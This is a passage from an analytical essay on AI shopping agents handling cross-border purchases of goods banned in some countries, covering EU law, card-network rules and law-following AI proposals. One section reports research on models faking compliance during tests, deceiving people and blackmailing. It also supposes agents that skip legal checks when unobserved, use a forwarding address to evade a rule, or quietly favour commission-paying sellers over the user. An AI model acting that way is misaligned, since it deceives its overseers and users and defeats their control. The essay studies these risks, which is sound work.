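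The European Law Institute's non-binding principles attribute a digital assistant's actions to its user. To address the provider's influence, they also recommend that users be able to set the criteria for a purchase and that the provider disclose conflicts of interest, such as commissions from certain shops.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published work on AI agents in March 2026. Based on existing law, its guidance holds a business responsible for an AI agent it uses with customers, much as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the software. This principle is clear for a shop's own sales agent but less helpful for a buyer's agent, because the shop didn't choose the software and the software provider isn't selling the goods.

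These approaches are easier to reconcile than the separate categories suggest. In the Dublin order, the agent can be the user's tool in dealings with the German shop, while the provider is a trader towards the user and is responsible for misleading advice. If the shop had supplied its catalogue and the user had paid inside the provider's app, the marketplace duties should apply as well. A provider that sells shops a better place in the results should not be allowed to call its product a mere tool.

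New legislation may settle some of this. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations on top of the existing ones. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists AI agents that act on people's behalf among the problems the proposal addresses. But *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether it would protect consumers well when agents are involved. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, so a provider that launches an agent now has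 to work with the existing categories.

### Can a shop shut the agent out?

A user can authorise an agent to shop, but the shop may still refuse to deal with it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. The assistant entered anyway, without identifying itself to Amazon's servers as an agent. Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, both of which target unauthorised access to computers.

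The district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon. The judge decided that the user's permission was not enough because Amazon had not authorised the access (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, found it unlikely that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. On the evidence before the court, those servers never connect to Amazon's. It is therefore the user who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. The opinion describes the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary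 users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

The opinion does not give agent providers a general right to access online stores. In a footnote, Smith leaves Amazon free to regulate access through the terms of service its users accept, and the opinion does not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists contract and intellectual-property claims as other possibilities. If the user is the one accessing the store, then the user is also breaking its terms, and Amazon could close the user's account without suing Perplexity.

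Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court. Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The ruling depended on how data moved between the computers, so new evidence on that point could change the outcome.

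In September, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent, citing security, privacy and transparency, after having asked Meta to leave Amazon out of it (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). TechSpot reports that when Muse tries to shop there, a pop-up window now appears with a notice that it is not authorised. Amazon alleges that Muse captures customers' login details and hides that it is an agent. Meta had said that Muse stores those details securely and that the AI itself never sees them.

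The Perplexity ruling may protect Meta less than it protects Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer, but Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so Amazon could argue that Meta's own servers are accessing its store directly. WSGR Data Advisor warns agent operators against this kind of direct connection.

Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, and software that goes straight to the cheapest item bypasses sponsored products. Herrera's *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (2026) reported that Meta and Amazon were discussing an end to the block by 25 November. The talks concern the handling of search results and advertising, according to The News International's *Meta's Muse shopping bot could get Amazon access back* (2026).

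European law gives the Dublin user little help against such a block. The Geo-blocking Regulation prohibits discrimination by nationality or residence, but a shop that refuses every agent treats Irish and German customers alike. An early version of the European Law Institute's principles would have discouraged traders from putting up barriers to digital assistants, but no EU law now requires a shop to admit them.

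A provider might disguise its agent as a human shopper because shops can more easily block an agent that identifies itself. The user would bear much of the risk, because the shop could close the user's account. If a shop refuses agents, the agent should tell the user, who can then order by hand or buy elsewhere.

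## What do card networks require when goods are banned in one country?

Amazon's terms bind only people who use Amazon, but Visa's and Mastercard's rules apply to most online shops and to the banks on both sides of a payment. Some of these rules deal with goods that are legal in one country and illegal in another. A shop that breaks the rules and can no longer take cards as a result may lose much of its trade.

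### How the rules reach the shop

Mastercard normally has no contract with a small German shop. It licenses banks, which agree to follow its rules, and one of those banks, the acquirer, signs an agreement with the shop. The *Mastercard Rules* of 2 June (Mastercard, 2026) make the acquirer responsible for every merchant it serves and for any service providers those merchants use. If the shop breaks a rule, Mastercard can charge the acquirer an assessment, and the acquirer must promptly make the shop stop. The merchant agreement usually lets the acquirer recover such charges from the shop.

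A shop may have more to fear from losing its merchant account. Acquirers use a Mastercard database called MATCH to report merchants they have dropped, with a code for the reason. Other acquirers can see the entry, so a shop on the list may struggle to find another bank to process its card payments.

The user has a contract with the card issuer but not with the network. The April 2024 edition of Visa's rulebook requires issuers to forbid cardholders to use a card for any unlawful purpose, including buying prohibited goods (Visa, 2024). A Dublin user who pays for a banned can may therefore break an agreement with the bank as well as Irish law. An agent provider that takes the user's money and then pays the shop is probably a merchant, but filling in a card form for the user does not by itself make it one.

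### Mastercard's rule on illegal sales

Rule 5.12.7 prohibits merchants and banks from putting an illegal transaction through Mastercard's system. A sale must be "in full compliance with law then applicable" to the acquirer, the issuer, the merchant, the cardholder, the cards and Mastercard, so several countries' laws can apply at once. In the Dublin order, these include German law for the shop and Irish law for the user and the issuer. US law also applies because Mastercard is a US company, so US sanctions could rule out a card payment for Cuban rum between two Europeans.

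This looks like the strictest-law rule, but the word "applicable" allows a narrower reading. Irish law generally applies to an Irish bank, but the Firearms Act does not cover a can that stays in Munich. On that reading, the Irishwoman who lives there can use her old Dublin card. The narrower reading seems better, because otherwise a tourist's card would be subject to its home country's bans everywhere, and a visitor from a country that prohibits alcohol could not use a card from home to buy a beer in Munich.

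Mastercard may charge an acquirer that breaks Rule 5.12.7 $200,000 for each merchant involved. If the acquirer can show by clear and convincing evidence that the violation began less than 80 days before Mastercard notified it, Mastercard may instead charge $2,500 a day, counted from the first day of the violation. Eighty days at that rate comes to $200,000, so an acquirer that can prove the problem is recent can pay less. An acquirer that ignores a warning, or receives several, may also have to pay for an outside audit.

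These amounts far exceed the price of a €20 can, of which the acquirer keeps only a small share. Mastercard can choose whether to impose them and is unlikely to do so over one parcel. But an acquirer worried about them has good reason to drop a shop with a few doubtful products rather than study the firearms laws of every country the shop ships to.

Mastercard has a more specific rule for marketplaces that take card payments for sellers who do not accept cards there themselves. These marketplaces must regularly check that their transactions are legal in the places where the marketplace, the cardholder and the seller are located. This goes further than the EU's Digital Services Act. An agent provider that sold other firms' goods inside its own app and took the payment could have the same duty.

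### Blocking cards from one country

Mastercard has a more precise rule for pirated and counterfeit goods. Point 3 of its *Anti-Piracy Policy* applies when a merchant is in a country where selling the disputed product online is legal. The acquirer must suspend or end the merchant's sales to cardholders whose accounts were issued in countries where the sale is illegal, but the merchant can keep selling to everyone else.

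The process normally starts with a complaint. If police provide evidence of illegal sales, the acquirer has two business days to investigate and report. If a trademark or copyright owner complains without police involvement, the acquirer has five business days, and the owner must first supply evidence that includes at least three warning letters to the site.

The policy does not cover weapons, but it shows how a network could respect one country's ban without imposing it elsewhere. An acquirer could approve pepper spray purchases at the German shop made with German cards and decline those made with Irish cards. However, a card's country is only a rough guide to where the goods will go. The acquirer would approve a purchase by a Dublin resident with an account at a German online bank and decline one by the Irishwoman in Munich.

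Visa's *Report Brand Abuse* describes a similar complaint process without that automatic division by country. The owner must show that its rights would prohibit the sale in the merchant's country or in a country where the merchant has sold or offered the goods. If the merchant will not stop the sales and cannot show a genuine legal dispute, Visa expects the acquirer to end the merchant's Visa payments. If there is a genuine dispute, Visa tells the owner to take it up with the merchant or the acquirer.

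### Does Visa require legality in both countries?

Visa's *Combatting illegal activity* clearly requires one type of merchant, sellers of adult content, to comply with the law of both the buyer's and the seller's jurisdictions. If a merchant can't or won't comply, the acquirer must end its Visa payments.

Visa's general provisions on illegal transactions are less specific. Under the April 2024 edition, an acquirer must not accept a transaction that it knows is illegal, or that it or the merchant should have known was illegal. Merchants must make a similar promise in their agreements. Neither provision specifies which country's law applies. The German shop could argue that it checked German law and had no reason to know about the Irish Firearms Act. That argument would be weaker if the shop listed Ireland as a delivery country, and much weaker if Irish customs had already returned some of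 its parcels.

Unlike Visa's general rule, Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 has no condition about knowledge, so a shop can break it by an honest mistake that Visa's rule might excuse. Visa omits some security-related and commercially sensitive material from the public edition of its rulebook, so an agent provider can't study every detail of Visa's position. Visa also revises the rulebook regularly, so the wording may have changed since 2024.

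Visa applies extra checks to merchants that operate legally but carry a high risk of illegal sales. The *Visa Integrity Risk Program* guide (Visa, 2023) divides these merchants into three tiers. The highest tier includes online pharmacies, gambling, dating services and adult content, and an acquirer needs separate approval for each category. Cross-border online tobacco sales are in the lowest tier. The guide lists no category for weapons or self-defence sprays, so a hunting shop would not need to register under the program merely because it sold the can of spray.

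The programme is more useful for the medicine orders discussed earlier. Before an online pharmacy can take Visa cards, its acquirer must normally examine the pharmacy's controls and register it. That makes a fake pharmacy less likely, but an agent cannot tell from the registration whether a particular medicine may enter the user's country.

### Where is the merchant?

Both networks need to know a merchant's country, partly because fees and the acquirer's territory depend on it. For an online sale, Visa by default uses the country of the merchant's principal place of business. An acquirer can assign another country only if staff there do the business behind the sale, the merchant charges sales tax on the sale, and that country's law governs the contract with the buyer. Inside the European Economic Area, those activities can be spread across several member countries.

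Visa's *Providing the Proper Location of Your Merchant Business* (2017) gives the example of an online merchant based in the United Arab Emirates with an outlet in Singapore. The merchant may record a sale as Singaporean only if the Singapore staff are accountable for it, the merchant pays Singapore's goods and services tax, and Singapore law governs the contract. All its other sales count as Emirati.

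Mastercard applies four tests to an online merchant. The merchant must do business in the country, hold the necessary permits, comply with the country's tax rules, and accept its laws and courts in the terms of sale, except where local consumer law permits otherwise. A post office box, a web address or a server is not enough.

The networks therefore use the governing law as evidence of where a merchant is. They do not decide which law governs, so Irish consumer protection law can still apply to a sale that both networks treat as German.

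Mastercard requires a shop to display its name and physical address before asking for card details, so that the buyer can tell whether the payment will cross a border. An agent can use this information to work out which country's law probably regulates the seller, but not whether the goods are legal at the delivery address.

### What the network can see

When the German shop requests payment for the can, the message identifies the shop, its city and country, the amount, the currency and the card. It also contains a merchant category code, a four-digit number for the type of business. Under Mastercard's rules, this code normally reflects the merchant's main business, so a can of spray and a pair of boots from the same hunting shop have the same code. The exceptions are gambling and a few financial products, which must have their own codes.

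Visa says it cannot see "the specific goods or services sold with each transaction". Some corporate cards do transmit itemised invoices, and the identity check for an online payment can include a delivery address. Banks use that address mainly to detect fraud and do not compare it with a list of the weapons each country prohibits.

| Fact about the order | Shop | Card network | Issuer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
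| The item | Yes | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |
| Merchant category code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Shop's country | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if displayed |
| Card's country | Usually | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Delivery address | Yes | Usually not | Sometimes | Yes |
| User's home address | Sometimes | Usually not | Yes | Often |

An issuer can't make up for the missing information by blocking whole groups of shops, because Visa prohibits issuers from declining payments wholesale by geography, type of transaction or similar criteria unless the law or Visa's rules permit it or there is an immediate fraud threat. An issuer must decline a payment that it has determined to be illegal, but an Irish bank that sees only "€20, hunting shop, Germany" can't determine that.

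The networks therefore enforce their rules on ordinary goods mostly after the sale. They act on reports from police, rights owners and campaign groups, and use software to look for merchants that conceal what they sell. Visa reports that acquirers took action against, or ended the accounts of, five times as many non-compliant merchants in 2024 as in 2020. Without the underlying numbers, it is hard to know whether illegal sales fell or Visa just found more of them.

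A successful payment is therefore poor evidence that the goods are legal. The agent usually has better information than the network, because it can check the item and the address before anyone pays.

### Steam and itch.io

The main criticism of the networks is that their rules also stop legal sales. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter urging payment companies to stop processing payments for games that depicted rape, incest and child sexual abuse. The letter named two online game stores, Steam and itch.io.

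Valve, which runs Steam, then removed several adult games and prohibited content that might violate the standards of its payment processors or the related card networks and banks. Itch.io hid its adult games from search and browsing while it reviewed them, which affected many developers whose work was legal. Those developers and their supporters objected that payment companies were deciding what adults could buy.

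Mastercard replied on 1 August 2025 that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game platforms, and that its network allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, however, said that Mastercard had declined to deal with it directly, and that payment processors had rejected Steam's policy of selling games that were legal to distribute. According to Valve, the processors cited Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

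Both accounts could be true. Mastercard may never have looked at a game, while processors that feared an assessment removed more than Mastercard would have required. But Mastercard's reply left out part of its rule. The edition that Mastercard (2025) published that June also prohibited legal transactions that, in the company's sole discretion, might damage its goodwill, including those involving patently offensive material without serious artistic value. The 2026 edition keeps those provisions and adds AI-generated images.

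In the networks' defence, some of the content may have been illegal in some of the countries where Steam sells games. Visa and Mastercard can't inspect every game, and a private company normally has some freedom to choose its business partners. Visa's stated policy is to process any legal transaction. These arguments would be stronger if merchants had many alternatives to the two networks or could appeal. Mastercard lets a bank ask a senior executive to review an assessment, but that provision doesn't give the merchant, developer or buyer the same right.

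The dispute means that an agent can't treat a declined payment as proof that the goods are illegal. If a processor drops the German hunting shop because it considers sprays risky, the can is still legal in Germany. The agent should tell the user that the payment failed, without claiming that the purchase was illegal.

### What the agent programmes add

In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce. Both programmes let approved agents pay without handling the user's card number. The user enrols a card with the agent and proves to the issuer that the card is theirs. The network then supplies a token, a substitute number that works only under set conditions. The user can set a spending limit, and the network or the issuer can decline a payment that exceeds it.

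Shops also need to tell an approved agent from an unknown bot. In October 2025 Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, under which an agent cryptographically signs the messages it sends to a shop. The shop can check the signature before letting the agent continue. Other schemes add a signed purchase mandate, which the bank can check against the order.

These measures help establish who is paying and whether the user agreed, but not whether the item is legal at its destination. If the Dublin user authorises "a pepper spray for under €20", the token, the signature and the mandate can all be valid while the agent buys a prohibited weapon. A limit on merchant categories would not help much either, because blocking the spray this way would also block everything else the hunting shop sells.

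Mastercard requires issuers to offer transaction alerts on most consumer cards and strongly recommends them for payments abroad. An alert could show the user that the agent had bought from Germany, but it would arrive after the order and would not mention the Firearms Act.

Registration could matter more in the long run, because a network that can recognise an agent's payments could trace a series of complaints to one provider and withdraw its approval. Rule 5.12.7 currently puts most of the pressure on the shop's acquirer, even if a badly designed agent chose the product and entered the address. It would make sense for the agent's provider to share responsibility, because it can add a legal check to its software more easily than an acquirer can examine every parcel.

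### Paying in stablecoins

An agent can avoid the card networks by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. If the agent sends them directly from the user's wallet to the shop's, there is no issuer or acquirer, and Rule 5.12.7 does not apply. Some companies that issue stablecoins can freeze the tokens in a wallet, but they mostly do so in cases involving sanctions, theft or court orders.

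Paying with a stablecoin does not change the Irish restrictions on import and possession. The user loses some protection, because a stablecoin transfer is usually final and there is no card issuer to ask for the money back. If customs seize the can, the user has to seek a refund from the shop.

Card rules apply again if a card is used at any point. *What rules has Visa introduced for digital currency and NFT merchants*, a guide by the payment processor Checkout.com, explains that firms which use Visa to convert ordinary money into cryptocurrency, or back, had to register as "Ramp Providers" by 30 April 2026. From that date, payment requests also had to indicate the type of digital asset, with stablecoins as a separate type. Visa would then see from the payment that an Irish cardholder had bought stablecoins, but not that the agent later spent them on pepper spray.

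Card and stablecoin payment systems are also starting to overlap. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported on 18 March 2026 that Visa was adding card payments to the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo developed for payments made by software. An agent may soon be able to choose between a card and a stablecoin at the same checkout. A provider should not let the agent switch to stablecoins because a card payment failed on legal grounds, just as it should not let the agent use a forwarding address to get around a shop's delivery limits.

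### The Dublin order on a card

If the Dublin user pays by Mastercard, the order probably breaks Rule 5.12.7. The sale complies with German law, but the cardholder would import and possess a firearm without the licence and certificate that Irish law requires. The shop could object that the rule concerns the sale, while the Irish restrictions apply to what happens to the can afterwards. That objection is fair for a can sold over the counter in Munich, but less convincing when the shop has agreed to deliver to Dublin, because the sale then includes sending the can to a place where the buyer can't legally receive it.

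Changing the card or the delivery address shows why the card's country is a poor substitute for the destination.

| Purchase | Rule 5.12.7 | If the acquirer blocked only Irish cards |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin resident, Irish card, delivery to Dublin | Probably broken | Declined |
| Dublin resident, German card, delivery to Dublin | Probably broken | Approved |
| Irishwoman living in Munich, Irish card, can stays in Munich | Probably not broken | Declined |

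With a Visa card, the outcome depends more on what the shop and its acquirer should have known, although the user's agreement with the issuer would prohibit the purchase either way. In practice, both networks would probably approve the payment, because it would look like any other small purchase from a German hunting shop on an Irish card, such as an order for boots.

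## Whose law do scholars and AI developers say an agent should obey?

The card networks put most of the pressure over an illegal sale on the shop's bank and very little on the company that built the agent. Some legal scholars would start with the agent itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for want them. It argues that an agent should be loyal to its user only within the law, and calls agents without that limit "AI henchmen".

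The article is mainly about agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, rather than shopping agents in particular. It focuses especially on agents that work for governments, because officials and states are often immune from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which requirements private companies' agents should have to meet before release, but they suggest that developers could at least have to disclose which laws, if any, their agents are instructed to follow.

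### Two versions of law-following

In the modest version, an agent avoids making its user or anyone else break the law. Before ordering the pepper spray, it checks whether the Dublin user would commit an offence by importing or possessing it. This version requires no change to the law.

In the more ambitious version, which O'Keefe and colleagues favour, the law imposes duties on the agent itself. Hernandez Delgado (2025) criticises much of the proposal in *The Law-Following AI Framework* but considers this part feasible. Spanish law already recognises entities without legal personality, such as investment funds and communities of property owners, which have their own tax numbers and can be sued or fined. An AI agent could similarly have a fund set aside to pay its fines.

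More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), some feared that legal duties for agents would draw attention away from developers. Others thought that a court could not fairly judge an agent that had duties but no rights, such as a right to appeal.

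The ambitious version leaves open the main question about the Dublin order, which is which country's duties the agent has. Ireland might impose duties on every agent that buys for people in Ireland, and the United States might impose different ones on every agent run by a US company. The same agent could then have both sets of duties.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe a position between the two. They survey research on "legal alignment", which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. In one approach, the system follows the rules that would apply to it if it were human, whether or not they apply to software.

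That approach could change the outcome for the patient in Berlin, who may order certain medicines from another EU country only if no commercial intermediary is involved. A human who arranged such orders for profit would be an intermediary, so an agent that behaved as if it were human would have to refuse. An agent that only made sure its user obeyed the law could place the order if German courts regarded it as the patient's tool.

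### Which laws, and from which country?

O'Keefe and colleagues include the question of which laws an agent should obey in their research agenda, and begin by ranking laws by importance. They say it matters more that an agent not commit murder than that it not jaywalk, and that a duty to obey literally every law may be too burdensome. This ranking doesn't settle the pepper-spray order, because Ireland and Germany disagree about how serious possession is. Ireland can imprison someone for possessing a can that German shops sell without a licence.

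The article also discusses how an agent should deal with unclear law. One option is to predict how a court would decide, but for a cross-border purchase the agent would first have to know which court. An Irish criminal court would ask whether the user had a firearm certificate, while a German civil court might ask only who owes whom €20. The article sensibly adds that the agent may not base its prediction on bribing a judge or hiding evidence. By the same reasoning, it should not treat the order as legal just because customs officers would probably miss the parcel.

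The workshop proceedings address differences between countries only in a passing remark that many tests of legal AI depend on the jurisdiction for which they were written. Hernandez Delgado goes further, arguing that treating the law as a stable stand-in for a society's values ignores the possibility that legal systems conflict.

Kolt and colleagues address the question most directly. They treat the choice of jurisdiction as a design decision that should be based on established principles of conflict of laws. Their options include the place where the system operates, the locations of its servers, developer, deployer and user, and the location of people whom its actions affect or are likely to affect.

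| Option | Country in the Dublin order |
|---|---|
| Where the agent operates | Unclear, since it orders from a German site for someone in Ireland |
| Where its servers are | Wherever the provider runs or rents computers |
| Where the developer is | The United States, if a US company built the model |
| Where the deployer is | The United States, or Ireland if the provider serves Europeans through an Irish subsidiary |
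| Where the user is | Ireland |
| Where affected people are | Mainly Ireland |

Kolt and colleagues don't choose among these options, but they expect an agent to determine the jurisdiction for each decision or action. This fits the step-by-step rule better than the strictest-law rule. An agent that applied one country's law to the whole order would get something wrong, because German law governs how the shop sells the can and Irish law governs who may have it.

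Kolt and colleagues also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the choice. Users are the weakest candidates for deciding which bans apply. If a user in Dublin could tell the agent to apply German law, the user could avoid Irish bans, which courts do not let people do through a choice-of-law clause. Courts usually rule only after something has gone wrong. Until legislators act, developers will make most of these decisions, so Kolt and colleagues want outsiders to be able to see which jurisdiction a developer has chosen.

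They suggest that an agent could work out which law applies from location data, account information and legal agreements that name a jurisdiction, along with an up-to-date database of each country's laws. But location data may show that the user is on holiday in Spain while the parcel is going to Dublin, and a choice of law in an agreement doesn't override a ban.

### Where loyalty stops in agency law

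Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, a human agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions. The agent has no duty to follow unlawful ones and can be personally liable for carrying them out.

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) apply these ideas to software that shops. They write that "the principal's authority never supersedes the law" and conclude that developers should train an agent to be loyal to its user except when an action would break the law.

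They worry more that the agent may serve the company that runs it instead of the user. In one example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and pays $450 because the company has a deal with that seller. The user never learns of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

A legal check could hide the same conflict of interest. Suppose the agent tells the Dublin user that pepper spray is illegal and recommends an expensive personal alarm from a shop that pays the provider a commission. The legal advice is correct, but the user can't tell whether the agent looked for cheaper alarms. An agent that refuses on legal grounds should name the law so the user can check it, and should disclose any commission on the alternative.

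Agency law gives less guidance on which country's law determines what is lawful. A human buyer's location partly settles the question. A friend who buys the can in Munich has to obey German law, and Irish law applies once the friend carries it into Dublin. Software is not in any country in this sense, so if developers build an agent to behave as a human would, they have to decide where that imaginary human is. The human could not accept the can if they were with the user in Dublin, but could buy one for self-defence if they were beside a server in Virginia.

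The agent is better compared to a human buyer who travels with the order from the shop to the user's door and obeys the local law at each stage, which is close to the step-by-step rule.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by authority. Its rule on legal compliance is at the "system" level, so neither a business that builds an app on the model nor the app's user can override it. For example, a shop could not switch it off by writing "ignore foreign weapons laws" into its instructions.

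Under this rule, the model should operate within applicable legal constraints, including local law where OpenAI deploys a model locally. Those constraints can vary with context, such as the location of the developer (the business that builds on OpenAI's model) or the user. In the Dublin order, the developer is the US agent provider and the user is in Ireland. Because these locations are only examples, the seller's country or the delivery address could also matter, but the rule mentions neither.

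The rest of the rule mainly covers what a model writes. If local law forces the model to leave something out, it must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. A purchasing agent could apply the same principle to search results, for example by telling a Dublin user that it has hidden pepper spray because of Irish law.

An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec was more direct about actions. It said the assistant must not engage in illegal activity, including "directly taking illegal actions", as the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. That wording fits a purchasing agent fairly well, but it doesn't specify whose law makes an action illegal.

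OpenAI also says its models may not make it a goal to act "as an enforcer of laws or morality", for example by whistleblowing. A model can therefore decline to order the can, but it should not report the user to Irish customs. If a user wants forbidden help with a permissible goal, the model should offer another way to reach it, such as a personal alarm for the walk home.

The *Model Spec* puts a few "red-line" principles above legal compliance, including that nobody should use OpenAI's models for persecution or mass surveillance. These principles protect people against extreme laws but give no guidance on a ban that is merely foolish.

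OpenAI has since revised the document, so its current wording on law may differ. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe August changes that mostly concern teenagers, false premises and the model's limits, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a further update on 29 October.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for them in January 2026. According to Kolt and colleagues, the original version drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but the new one does not incorporate such texts. The new constitution relies more on judgement and treats following relevant laws as part of conscientious professional work. It also bars businesses that use Claude from turning it against their own users in clearly illegal ways, such as violating consumer-protection law.

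The constitution also acknowledges more openly than the *Model Spec* that laws can fail, and it treats conscience as a backstop in case the law permits terrible acts or changes for the worse. These passages would give a purchasing agent good reason to take the Irish ban seriously, but they don't provide a way to choose between Irish and German law.

### Should an agent obey an unjust law?

Kolt and colleagues are firm that a well-aligned system will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority with no political power. An agent that picks which laws to obey could undermine the equal application of the law, but one that never resists any law could be at least as dangerous. One possible standard is international human rights. German courts reasoned similarly when they upheld contracts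 to smuggle people out of East Germany.

Disobeying an unjust law that prohibits a purchase can be riskier for the user than disobeying one that requires the agent to act. Suppose a government bans a novel by an opposition writer and orders shopping agents to report anyone who asks for it. A provider that refuses to report its users protects them, although it may have to leave the country. If the agent buys the novel, the user is in more danger, because the police will go to the delivery address.

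Even if the ban is unjust and civil disobedience would be admirable, the agent should not quietly place the order, because the person who could go to prison should make that choice. The agent can explain the ban and the possible penalty and leave the user to decide whether to buy the book some other way.

### Laws that people often ignore

Legislators often write laws assuming that the police will enforce them only some of the time. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that obeys every traffic law, even in a medical emergency when a human would speed. According to the workshop proceedings, people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, and automatic compliance could lead to rules being applied more strictly than legislators ever intended.

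A purchasing agent could have the same effect on shopping. Many people have brought home a cheese or a plant without looking up the import rules. If millions of them start buying through agents that check every rule, bans that hardly mattered before will become important.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes be able to take an action that may be unlawful, partly because it is hard to predict how a law applies. That is reasonable where the law is unclear or officials openly tolerate a practice, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with some personal imports of medicine. It is less reasonable where people just don't get caught. An agent can also repeat one person's small offence thousands of times, and a user it refuses can still order by hand. Neither unclear law nor official tolerance does much to justify the Dublin user's purchase, since Irish law punishes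 possession of pepper spray as a firearms offence.

### Companies that nobody elected

When a US company's agent refuses the Dublin order, the company is applying an Irish statute to an Irish resident, though Irish voters never chose the company to do so. The company may misread the statute, and the user cannot appeal the refusal in court.

Supporters of law-following AI reply that an agent needs some limits, and that if these don't come from the law, they will come from the company's own values, which supporters consider worse. OpenAI shares part of this concern. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

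The reply is good, but it also limits which laws an agent should apply. Irish law has legitimate authority over a Dublin resident because people in Ireland elect the parliament that makes it. That reason doesn't apply to a German who buys a can in Munich from a shop that uses an Irish payment company. Under the strictest-law rule, one country's voters would decide what people in other countries may buy. The legitimacy argument therefore supports the step-by-step rule. It is also weaker for laws from countries without free elections, as Kolt and colleagues recognise when they tie the law's legitimacy to democracy and the rule of law.

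The workshop proceedings warn of another kind of unfair refusal, in which an agent learns to use a stand-in for a protected characteristic. For example, it might refuse men more often than women because men commit more violent crime. A purchasing agent that guessed a user's country from a name or native language could turn down a lawful order in Munich because the customer seemed Irish. A delivery address is a fairer and more accurate basis for the decision.

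### Can an agent fake compliance?

Hernandez Delgado doubts that developers can reliably make an agent follow the law at all. She warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during tests but differently once oversight weakens. She cites experiments in which capable models deceived people, resorted to blackmail and overrode explicit prohibitions, and research on models that changed their behaviour when they recognised a test. She recommends legal tests designed to catch such changes, training that makes lawful conduct part of the model's self-image, and monitoring after release.

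A shopping agent has less reason to scheme than a model in a blackmail experiment, but if a company rewards the agent for completed orders, training may still teach it to skip the legal check whenever nobody is likely to notice.

An agent can also obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. If the provider instructs it never to have a weapon shipped from Germany to Ireland, it might have one sent to a forwarding address in Munich. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent needs some moral or social judgement to understand what a law is for, so law-following brings back the problem of values it was supposed to avoid. She is probably right about hard cases, but the forwarding address is easier because the agent already has the final destination, Dublin, where the user lives. The provider can therefore have ordinary software check that destination before releasing the payment, without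 relying on the model to respect the rule's purpose.

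## What should the agent do when goods are legal in one place and banned in another?

Checking the final destination before paying would stop the Dublin order. That check would not be enough for orders involving a traveller, a parcel that changes planes in a third country, or a buyer whose own government restricts what its citizens buy abroad. For those orders, the provider has to decide which countries' bans the agent will consider.

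### Seven possible rules

Five of the candidate rules look at one country each. The agent could follow the law of the seller's country, the country where the user normally lives, the country where the user is when placing the order, the country of delivery, or the country where the agent provider is based. The remaining two can involve several countries:

- Under the strictest-law rule, the agent lists every country with any link to the purchase and buys only if none of them bans the goods.
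- Under the step-by-step rule, the agent lists every step of the purchase, including what the user plans to do with the goods afterwards. For each step, it looks for laws that cover that act, by that person, in that place. It buys only if none of those laws prohibits the step.

The strictest-law rule isn't always stricter than the step-by-step rule, because it checks only whether the goods are banned and not whether each act in the purchase is legal. For example, if every country involved allows hiking boots but the shop belongs to someone on a sanctions list, an agent following the strictest-law rule would still buy the boots.

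### Six test purchases

The cases below include the Dublin order and five others in which the rules lead to different results. The agent provider is a US company in all of them.

- Spray to Dublin: a Dublin resident orders the can from the German shop for delivery at home.
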